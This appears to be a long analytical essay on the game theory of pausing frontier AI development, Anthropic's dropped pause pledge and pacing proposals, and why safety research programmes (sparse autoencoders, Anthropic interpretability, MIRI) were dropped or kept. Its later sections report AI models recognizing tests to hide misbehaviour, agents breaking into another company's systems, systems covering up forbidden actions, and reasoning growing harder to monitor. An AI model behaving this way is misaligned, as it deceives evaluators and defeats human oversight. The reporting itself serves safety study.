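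If racing alone is worth 3, the best choice depends on what the other developer does. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after Rousseau's story of hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. If the other developer pauses with probability p, pausing is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Pausing is better when p is more than one half.

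That cut-off depends on the payoffs. If the payoff from pausing alone were 0, p would have to exceed two thirds. A pause is also harder to start with more developers. If there are five, and one developer racing is enough to spoil the pause for the rest, each would need to think it more than 50% likely that the other four will all pause. If those four decide independently, each has to be at least 84% likely to pause.

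If one developer pauses first and in public, its rival can respond to the pause. A rival that would get 3 from racing alone will follow, because pausing together gives it 4, but one that would get 5 will race. Both kinds will race if the first developer races, which leaves the first developer with 2. Pausing first is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the rival will follow is above one in three. For a short trial pause, any chance above one in eleven is enough if the developer can resume as soon as it sees its rival racing, and so ends up with 1.8 instead of 1.

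These payoffs measure what each developer wants for itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that cared as much about its rival's payoff as its own would always pause, even if its rival raced, because the two would then get a total of 6 instead of the 4 they get when both race. A developer that says it acts for the good of the world therefore has to defend racing by arguing that pausing alone would be worse for the world, not just for the company, and showing that it is in a prisoner's dilemma doesn't establish that.

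### Professor Procrastinate

Should a developer plan around what people could do or what they will do? Philosophers argue about this using the case of Professor Procrastinate, which came up in Muñoz and Spencer's argument. He is invited to review a book. Suppose the outcome is worth 10 if he accepts and writes the review, 5 if he declines and someone else writes it, and 0 if he accepts and never writes it. He knows that if he accepted, he would never write it.

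*Actualists*, including Jackson and Pargetter, think the professor should decline, because what he ought to do depends on what would in fact happen. *Possibilists* think he should accept, because accepting is part of the best thing he can do and only his weakness stops him from doing the rest. Both views are awkward, since actualism implies that his unreliability excuses him and possibilism implies that he should take a step he knows will lead to the worst result. Doug Portmore defends a view in between, on which the professor should accept only if some resolution he could make today would lead him to write the review.

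The professor may also be able to commit himself to writing the review. Suppose he promises to pay the editor a fine if the review is late. If the promise gets him to write it, but the worry lowers the value of the outcome by 2, to 8, actualists and possibilists can both recommend making the promise over declining.

Neither view implies that a developer should pause merely because all developers could. Possibilists hold that people should do the best they themselves can do, and no developer can choose its rivals' actions. In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), Donald Regan described two people who each have a button. The result is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does and 0 if only one does. If neither pushes, each has done the best she could given what the other did, but the result is 4 worse than if both had pushed. Regan concluded that people should cooperate with whoever else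 is willing to, and follow the best joint plan given how everyone else will behave. A developer that followed this advice would find out which of its rivals are willing to cooperate before taking the race as given.

A developer's own future choices are more like the professor's. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic is in effect racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, after which it would pause and spend its lead on alignment research. This plan depends on the company's ability to stop at that point. On the professor's figures, staying out of the race would be better unless the company was more than 50% likely to stop.

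Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, gives some reason for doubt. Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before leaving, and was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for decisions that risked falling behind. By Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to think that pushing the frontier forward was desirable. This is one former employee's judgement, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely.

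### Second best

In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting the others can make things worse. For example, suppose a monopolist sells 60 units of a product whose manufacture causes pollution. Competing firms would sell 100, but because of the pollution, 70 would be best for society. If the government can't limit the pollution directly, breaking up the monopoly moves output from 10 units below the best level to 30 above it.

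The best outcome in both games also has two conditions, a pause by each developer. If its rival won't pause, a developer that pauses gets 1 instead of 2. So even if a general pause would be best, it doesn't follow that each developer should pause regardless of what the other does. But the theory isn't an argument for racing either, because Lipsey and Lancaster proved that going part of the way towards an ideal can do harm, and people still have to work out whether it does in a particular case.

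In 1969, the economist Harold Demsetz made a related criticism of what he called the "nirvana approach", which compares an existing arrangement with an ideal one instead of with an alternative that people could really set up. One error he listed was assuming that people could be different. A critic who compares today's race with a worldwide pause that everyone obeys makes this error. The fair comparison is with a pause that some developers evade, or one that ends badly. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) worries about the second possibility and thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and resume it later from a worse position.

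Defenders of racing can make the same mistake by comparing a botched pause with an ideal race, in which the most careful developer stays ahead, keeps its principles under commercial pressure and persuades governments to act in time.

### Anthropic's change of policy

The dispute over pausing alone is largely about a promise Anthropic made in 2023 and withdrew on February 24, 2026. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability.

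Anthropic had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same. In the introduction to the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It now argues that society should care about the total risk. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic says this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

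Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons for the change. Its tests had not clearly shown whether models had crossed the thresholds. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that more powerful models were available before the results were. Governments had also acted more slowly than the company had hoped, and one developer might be unable to meet the highest safety requirements alone. A report from the research organization RAND describes the level of security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

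These reasons differ in how well they support dropping the promise. Unclear thresholds are a reason to define the thresholds better, or to pause when in doubt. If the required safeguards are impossible, the old policy implied a long pause, and critics can say that the policy was meant to cause one. Only the collective action problem explains why such a pause would be bad for the world. The announcement also contains some counterevidence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first, so a developer acting alone did influence its rivals. But pausing is much harder than publishing a policy, and rivals that copied the policy might not copy a pause.

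### From pausing to pacing

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask any company to pause. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) describes three things safe development depends on: safety research, the ability to assess risk, and "capability restraint", which is the ability to hold development back when safety requires it.

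The statement may also have helped by shaping what developers expect of one another. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. In a stag hunt, each developer must be willing to pause, expect the others to be willing, and expect them to expect the same of it.

In September, Amodei (2026) took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought that pausing had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination between governments worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The other two require agreement from other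 companies and from governments.

On November 18, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, critics released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers point out that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of weakening its safety pledges and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the Center for AI Safety led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

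The signers do not agree on what Anthropic should do instead. They include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. They also include Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, identifies him with e/acc, a movement that wants faster technological progress. The statement can still be useful to investors and employees who chose Anthropic for its reputation for safety, since they can invest or work elsewhere. But it is an incomplete case for changing strategy because it does not include an alternative for the company to adopt.

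In his second essay, published on November 30, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are large, and that he thinks safe development is possible. Infeasibility and undesirability are separate objections. If rivals would not join a pause, a better outcome is out of reach. If a pause would be undesirable even with everyone in it, it is not a better outcome, and the collective action problem is irrelevant. Amodei accepts that there is a collective action problem for slowing down, which he favours, but not for stopping.

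Amodei also proposes a law that would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. In the meantime, Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. Amodei said this wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company has also delayed a training run.

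Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project to estimate how much these steps would slow AI development. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if it stayed in force throughout. The six-week delay to the training run would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland stresses that the figures for the longer wait are very uncertain.

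Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's offer to slow down almost too small to discuss. He compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. If the road ends at a cliff, a driver who will not stop gains little by slowing down. But Amodei thinks researchers can use the extra time to make AI safe, and on that view even a few weeks are worth having.

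### "Others will do it anyway"

Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise is a careful version of the common argument that holding back is pointless if someone else will go ahead. The strength of this argument depends on what rivals would do.

Even when rivals would build the same thing, they might build it later. Suppose the leading developer would finish a dangerous model in six months and its nearest rival in seven. If the leader pauses, the model arrives a month later. But the rival may have been copying the leader's methods or hurrying to keep up, and without a leader it might take nine months, in which case the pause would delay the model by three. CA23 predicts that Anthropic will end up with a lead of less than a month. If so, most of the benefit of a pause would have to come from its effect on rivals.

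Some risks also add up across developers, so removing one developer helps even if the rest carry on. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 9.6%. If one stops and the other four don't change, the chance falls to 7.8%. Anthropic worries that the others would become more dangerous, for example because nobody careful would be left to set an example or discover better safeguards. In this case, stopping would increase the overall chance of catastrophe only if each remaining developer's risk rose from 2% to more than about 2.5%.

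A developer has a better excuse for continuing if its own risk is lower. If the careful developer's risk were 1% and the others' were 2% each, the total would start at 8.7%, and the others' risk would need to rise only to about 2.25% each to cancel the benefit of its pause. Anthropic does not estimate, in either the introduction to its policy or the policy's announcement, how much its absence would raise other developers' risk. CA23, who is mostly critical of the company, thinks it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

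The argument can also be self-fulfilling. If two developers in the stag hunt each think the other is 60% likely to race, both race, and each appears to have been right. If each had put the chance at 40%, both would have paused and would also have appeared right. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a developer would race whatever it believed about the other, so its prediction doesn't affect its choice.

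One way to test a developer's reason for racing is to ask whether it would pause if it were sure that its rivals would. If it would, it is racing because it expects them to race, and better assurance could change its mind. If it would race anyway, "others will do it" is an excuse. *The MisAnthropic Statement* in effect suggests that Anthropic would race anyway when it accuses the company of trying "to amass power in the name of the greater good". Amodei's support for laws that would slow his own company along with its rivals is some evidence against this, though a company near the front may also gain from rules that stop others from overtaking it.

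Developers may have helped to create the race they now cite. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that AI companies stalled regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to make their voluntary commitments law. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which the company shows that responsible practices are possible and competition for staff and customers leads others to copy them. He tells recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic. But he admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

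Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade if even the best practices fall far short of what superintelligence requires. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company can still raise standards from second place, which weakens the case for being first.

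The value of some safety measures depends much less on rivals' plans. Fortune (2026) reported that after agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems, OpenAI introduced monitoring that automatically pauses a model if staff can't resolve an alert within 30 minutes. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. These steps make accidents less likely whether other developers race or pause, so the claim that others will race anyway is no argument against them.

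### Promising to pause if others do

Anthropic kept some of its commitments to delay, but an appendix to the new policy, still listed in the July revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), makes them depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary. If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce as cheaply, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

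A conditional commitment of this kind is an identified alternative because one company can write it down and follow it now, whereas no single company can choose a coordinated slowdown. The commitment can also change a rival's options. If a company credibly promises to pause if and only if its rival pauses, the rival can no longer hope to race alone. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, the rival then has to choose between both pausing, which gives it 4, and both racing, which gives it 2.

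But Anthropic's version is unlikely to start a slowdown. Its second condition requires competitors to be safe already, so if every developer adopted the same policy, they could all wait for one another indefinitely. A single careless competitor would release Anthropic from that commitment. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the conditions hold, though it says in many cases it won't have enough information to be sure. Developers could avoid the waiting with an agreement that takes effect only once a certain number of them have signed, as many treaties do, because nobody would have to go first.

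Any such agreement depends on catching cheats. Suppose two developers in the prisoner's dilemma agree to pause, and each has a probability d of discovering that the other is secretly racing, in which case both race. A cheat then gets 2d + 5(1 − d) = 5 − 3d on average, which is less than the 4 it would get by keeping its word if d is more than one third. The honest side needs a higher d than that to be comfortable, because against a determined cheat it gets 1 + d on average, which is less than the 2 it would get by racing from the start.

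Repetition also helps. If the developers choose again each month, and one that cheats gets 5 once and then 2 in every later month, cheating is a mistake as long as the chance of a further month is always above one third. But a developer that expects self-improving AI to give it a permanent lead may think it is in the last round.

Amodei calls outside evaluators "the key step" for verifying any agreement on pacing. Anthropic has begun working with them, and he notes that a White House accord has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Evaluators at Anthropic let its rivals check what it is doing. Until its rivals accept evaluators too, Anthropic knows no more about what they are doing than it did before, so it has just as much reason to race.

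Competition law can also forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei says that some useful kinds of coordination will need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. Leicht raises a more basic problem, that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. A waiting period of a stated length is at least a definite proposal that a company can adopt and an evaluator can check.

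Lifland would have developers pause AI research and development as soon as possible, whereas Anthropic's appendix has the company continue until others are safe. The pause would gain time and show China that the offer is serious, and negotiations would follow. If China turned out to be determined to race regardless, developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing to China. This approach is better if rivals are reasonably likely to follow and a failed attempt gives up little of the lead, as in the trial pause that needs only a one in eleven chance of success.

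Amodei objects that authoritarian states might get ahead. This objection is stronger when the pause is longer or the lead is smaller, so it has much less force against Anthropic's 14-day wait. Rivals can see the wait and copy it. If none of them does, Anthropic can end the experiment having lost a few weeks' use of its newest models. If some do, Anthropic will have learned that they would rather slow down together than race alone, and it can offer a longer wait next time.

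## Safety research programmes dropped or kept after bad results

A research team can change its own programme without the agreement from other developers that a coordinated slowdown would require. Three well-known groups in AI safety have announced such changes since the start of 2024. Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on one technique after a simpler one performed better in tests. Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction mainly because other work had become more urgent, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did so because it expected its research to fail.

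### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside AI models. A language model turns each word of a text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and people can rarely tell what any one number stands for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that converts these activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the originals from it. Researchers train it to minimize

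reconstruction error + λ × (number of non-zero entries),

where λ sets how heavily extra entries count against it. They hope that each entry, or *feature*, will stand for one readable concept. For example, one SAE with about 131,000 features has a feature that is active on the words "living room". If features like this matched the concepts that a model uses, researchers could look for one that stood for deception and watch when it became active.

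Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers could not check SAEs against the right answers. They mostly compared how well different SAEs rebuilt the activations with a given number of active features. In 2024, *EIS XIII*, a review of Anthropic's work on SAEs, said that the work offered illustrative examples but that it "does not yet show that SAEs are helpful and competitive" for finding and fixing faults in models. The review did not settle whether any other method was better.

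### Tests against simpler methods

Two teams ran the missing comparisons. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on *probing*. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict whether a text has some property, such as being grammatical or naming a place in Manhattan. They collected 113 labelled datasets and trained ordinary probes by five standard methods, including logistic regression. For the SAE probes, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between texts with and without the property, and ran logistic regression on those features alone.

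Kantamneni and colleagues then imagined someone who tries every available method on each dataset, keeps whichever does best on one batch of texts, and scores it on another batch to avoid the optimizer's curse. Adding SAE probes to the five standard methods made this person's results slightly worse. The researchers had expected SAEs to help more when the data were poor, but SAE probes gave no meaningful advantage with as few as two training texts, with one kind of text made rare, or with up to half of the labels flipped. They also tested the probes on altered texts. The "living room" feature scored 0.99 on English sentences, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but only 0.64 on French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

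Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes, which may have come from comparing them with weak alternatives. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, SAE probes that used only the last word of each text beat the standard methods on 2.2% of datasets. The figure rose to 19.6% when SAE probes could use the whole text but the standard probes still used only the last word. It fell to 8.7% once an ordinary probe could use the whole text too.

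In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported tests of sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes on a task closer to safety: detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks (text designed to get past a model's refusals), and the last test used jailbreaks and datasets that were new to the probes. The team had predicted that SAE probes would do better on this new data, because a probe limited to a few concepts should pick up fewer accidental patterns. Instead, an ordinary linear probe scored 0.999. Probes with a single SAE feature could not fit the training data, and probes with about 20 features did well on familiar data but noticeably worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

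These tests identified a better method and measured how much better it was, whereas Brown's proof about the positive-part estimator had given statisticians no better method to use. Linear probes also need little compute, so anyone who wanted a detector for harmful requests could switch at once. The team's larger decision was what to study next, and it moved to other projects, such as comparing versions of a model and studying models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive. Nobody had measured whether these projects would achieve more than further work on SAEs.

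Smith and colleagues called their own results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They also relied on other teams' failures to get good results from SAEs in probing, removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat other methods.

Several failed tests can justify abandoning a research programme when one would not. Suppose there is a 50% chance that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a big step forward. If they are, they succeed in half of all well-chosen tests, and if they are not, they succeed in a tenth. One failure lowers the 50% to 36%, and four independent failures lower it to about 9%. But if SAEs failed all four tests for the same reason, and that reason does not apply to their other uses, the four failures are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

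### The defenders' reply

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that the failures have a common cause. They say SAEs do badly when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, but are powerful tools for discovering concepts nobody has thought to look for. Peng and colleagues made the same case in a 2026 position paper. An ordinary probe can't directly replace an SAE for discovering unknown concepts, because someone has to label examples of a concept before training a probe to detect it.

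Both teams had found some support for this. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed an SAE feature that seemed to respond to question marks. This led them to discover that only their harmless requests included questions, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm. They corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probes that later beat the SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that picked out ungrammatical sentences in a standard dataset, including many wrongly labelled as grammatical. It was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe on the mislabelled sentences. But they later found that ordinary probes could also reveal faults like these, for example by running a probe on millions of words of other text and checking which words it responded to most strongly.

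By December 2025, the Google DeepMind team largely agreed with the defenders of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Its paper *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes SAEs as a powerful tool for discovery. The team had cut back its research on them because the technique "didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's levels of investment". It kept SAEs as a tool for more limited use but no longer prioritised improving them.

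The team also thought it should have found this out sooner. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, including work on better reconstruction, although nobody could say how much reconstruction error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible. Later results suggest that the usual scores were poor guides to SAE quality. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data with features they had chosen. Three of the four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variation in the data. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs often score about as well on untrained networks with random settings as on trained ones.

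These results weaken the defence too, since a tool for discovery ought to find things that are really there. But people who use SAEs to generate ideas can check each idea by other means, so a few good ideas may be enough to make SAEs useful.

SAEs now have a competitor in discovery as well. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced *Natural Language Autoencoders*, in which one language model describes activations in words and another rebuilds them from the description. When AI agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, those with this tool did better than the baselines. If the tool also proves better than SAEs at finding unknown concepts, Peng and colleagues' defence will be much weaker.

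### Anthropic's turn to shorter-term work

Anthropic's interpretability team previously had the more ambitious aim of understanding neural networks fully by splitting them into readable parts and working out how the parts produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that over the past year the team had shifted towards research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

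Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but several of Lindsey's reasons concern the growing urgency of other work. Developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, and newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why. Tools that translate activations into text have become good enough for Anthropic to use in its monitoring, but they are not reliable enough to be its main defence.

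The team could be right to shift even if its long-term agenda were as promising as ever. Suppose a full explanation of models would be worth 100 and has a 10% chance of arriving in time, while better monitors would be worth 15 and have a 60% chance. The long-term agenda then has a slightly higher expected value, 10 against 9. If models become harder to monitor by other means, better monitors might be worth 25, which would raise the short-term agenda's expected value to 15.

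The short-term approach has had some measurable successes. According to Google DeepMind, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% in Anthropic's pre-release tests, but this was because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction in the activations that was linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The team had found the direction by comparing the activations from just two prompts, and SAEs did no better. The team made the test more informative without fully explaining the model.

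Success on a measurable task can also mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test of such cases but fail against a model that deceived people strategically. Anthropic has kept some research that is less closely tied to immediate problems, including basic work on how models think and how they generalize from their training.

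### MIRI's turn to public communication

MIRI has changed strategy several times. Its founders set it up in 2000 to develop smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the alignment problem. Without the assumption, MIRI had good reason to stop even before it had a replacement strategy, because speeding up AI could do more harm than doing nothing.

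In December 2020, Nate Soares wrote that a research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan while continuing some research on a smaller scale. In January 2024, it announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It aimed to persuade governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

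MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time and more hopeful that governments would act. Politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. At a meeting in the US Senate, for example, the majority leader asked those present for their probability of doom. MIRI still thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed.

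Expecting to fail is not enough reason to leave a research programme, because the replacement may be worse. Suppose MIRI's policy work would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points. MIRI should switch to policy if its research would raise the chance by only 0.2 points, but stay with research if it would raise the chance by 1 point, even though either plan would almost certainly fail. The figures should measure only the difference MIRI itself would make, since other people will work on both problems whatever it does.

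MIRI compared the two plans, but only by judgement. It had some evidence that people would listen, including an article by Yudkowsky that was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. This is much weaker evidence that governments would agree to a halt and enforce it. When both plans have such a small chance of success, a modest error in either estimate could change which one looks better.

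The value of each plan also depends on the other. Suppose there is a 4% chance of an international halt. If alignment researchers keep working, they have a 50% chance of solving the problem during the halt, but if most of them have left the field, the chance is only 10%. The overall chance of a halt that leads to a solution is then 2% in the first case and 0.4% in the second. In December 2024, MIRI still supported some alignment work, although it thought that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research (MIRI, 2024).

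In a footnote to MIRI's announcement, a staff member argued that MIRI could contribute most in the medium to long term through research. She wanted more technical work to support regulation, such as research on safety standards, and expected more from influencing AI companies than from hoping for substantial regulation within three years. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum welcomed the change but wondered whether people hired for their technical knowledge could do outreach, which may require quite different skills. So even if policy work is more promising in general, MIRI could be wrong to move its own researchers into it.

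### Why keep people on an approach that looks worse?

Another reader of the announcement thought it was too early to give up on solving alignment. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches, many of them with similar assumptions, and wanted more people to work from different starting points. Similarly, late nineteenth-century physicists spent decades searching for the ether because they all assumed absolute rest. That example favours the reader's argument because we know that someone eventually found a better theory. Still, if most attempts at alignment have relied on the same assumptions, their failures are weaker evidence about other approaches.

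Even when researchers agree about which approach is best, they may do better if some of them work on another. Suppose a field has ten teams and two approaches. Approach A has a 60% chance of being workable, and approach B has a 30% chance. If an approach is workable, each team that tries it has a 50% chance of success, independently of the other teams.

| Teams on A | Teams on B | Chance that at least one team succeeds |
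|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 59.9% |
| 8 | 2 | 68.8% |
| 6 | 4 | 70.6% |
| 5 | 5 | 70.3% |
| 0 | 10 | 30.0% |

A team working on approach A has a 30% chance of success, compared with 15% for a team on approach B. If every team chose the approach with the better odds, all ten would work on A. But if A is workable, nine teams will almost certainly succeed without the tenth. The tenth team adds about a hundred times more to the field's chance of success by moving to B, where it is the only team.

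In a smaller field, it can be better for everyone to work on the same approach. With only two teams, putting both on A gives a 45% chance of success, while putting one on each approach gives 40.5%. Researchers deciding whether to leave an approach therefore need to know how many others are working on it. Google DeepMind reasons similarly about the attempt to explain neural networks completely. It calls this work "one bet among several" and doesn't think the work should stop, but expects an additional researcher to achieve more by working on specific safety problems.

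Trying an unpromising approach can also show whether it deserves more work. Suppose a team's current programme produces 10 units of value a year. A neglected alternative has a 5% chance of producing 40 a year and otherwise produces nothing, and a year's work would show which. Trying it loses 8 units on average in the first year and gains 1.5 in each later year. This is worthwhile if ten years remain, but not if five do. Groups that expect powerful AI soon therefore have less reason to explore, unless others can use what they learn. If ten teams could switch after one of them had tried the alternative, their combined gain would average 15 units a year, enough to make up for the loss within a year.

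Interpretability researchers may have given up on neurons too early. They turned to sparse autoencoders because neurons, the basic units of a model, seemed unreadable. A 2023 project at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of them were interpretable. Nick Cammarata, who started that project, now argues that the field misread the early evidence. Neurons in a modern open model can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and his *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that roughly 90% of these directions have one main job. The figure depends on what counts as one job, but other research also suggests that the field was too pessimistic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them active. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about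 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Moving away from neurons may still have been reasonable in 2023, given the tools and models researchers had. But conditions changed, and researchers had to study neurons again to learn that the old results no longer held. Smith and colleagues allowed for such a change with SAEs, saying they might return to them if they found an important and tractable line of research, or if someone made significant progress on the technique's main faults.

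People could misuse this argument to defend any failing programme, but it supports only keeping a few teams on an approach that has some chance of success and differs from what others are doing. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the researchers who ran the 113-dataset comparison, says that it is reasonable for someone with a promising direction to keep working on SAEs, but that this is different from believing that current SAEs are great. The number of teams that stay also matters. In the table, the fifth team to join approach B slightly lowers the field's chance of success.

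## Rules proposed in place of Maxipok

Researchers who stopped using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful requests could switch to linear probes, which had already done better in tests. Nobody has run a comparable test of Maxipok against the rules that might replace it. Cotton-Barratt wanted practical guidelines for finding better things to do, and a few proposals could provide them. A funder considering one of them would want to know what following it involves, how often its users would pick well, how much harm they would do when they picked badly, and whether rivals could agree to it.

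### Grand challenges

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi suggest that altruists tackle "grand challenges". They define these as events whose surrounding decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. Their examples are the rights of digital beings, the governance of space, and the institutions in place during the transition to AGI. Large enough existential risks also qualify. For example, removing a 1% chance of extinction raises expected value by about 1%, ten times the minimum.

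The 0.1% bar applies to events, but funders choose between grants. Space governance could easily pass the bar even if every available grant on it would achieve nothing. The rule can identify topics to look into, but someone following it still needs another way to choose projects.

The bar is also hard to apply. The imaginary expiry clause in a space treaty had a 5% chance of averting a lock-in that would have reduced the future's value by 2%. The product is 0.1%, so the decision about the clause just qualifies. But if each guess is typically wrong by a factor of 3, and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 4.7. The true figure could easily be 0.02% or 0.5%, so two careful funders could disagree about whether the treaty is a grand challenge.

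An earlier definition is easier to use. In March 2025, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse used "grand challenges" for developments that raise "consequential and hard-to-reverse decisions", according to *Our research* from Forethought, where MacAskill works and which researches how to prepare for very fast AI progress. People can often tell that a decision will be hard to reverse without knowing how much is at stake. For example, giving away territory is harder for a government to reverse than passing a tax. This definition doesn't rank the challenges either, but two funders are more likely to agree on what belongs on the list.

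### Delaying and improving lock-in

MacAskill and Assadi end with a broader rule: "avoid negative lock-in events, and improve any lock-ins that do occur." An existential catastrophe is a negative lock-in, so the rule extends Maxipok to smaller permanent losses.

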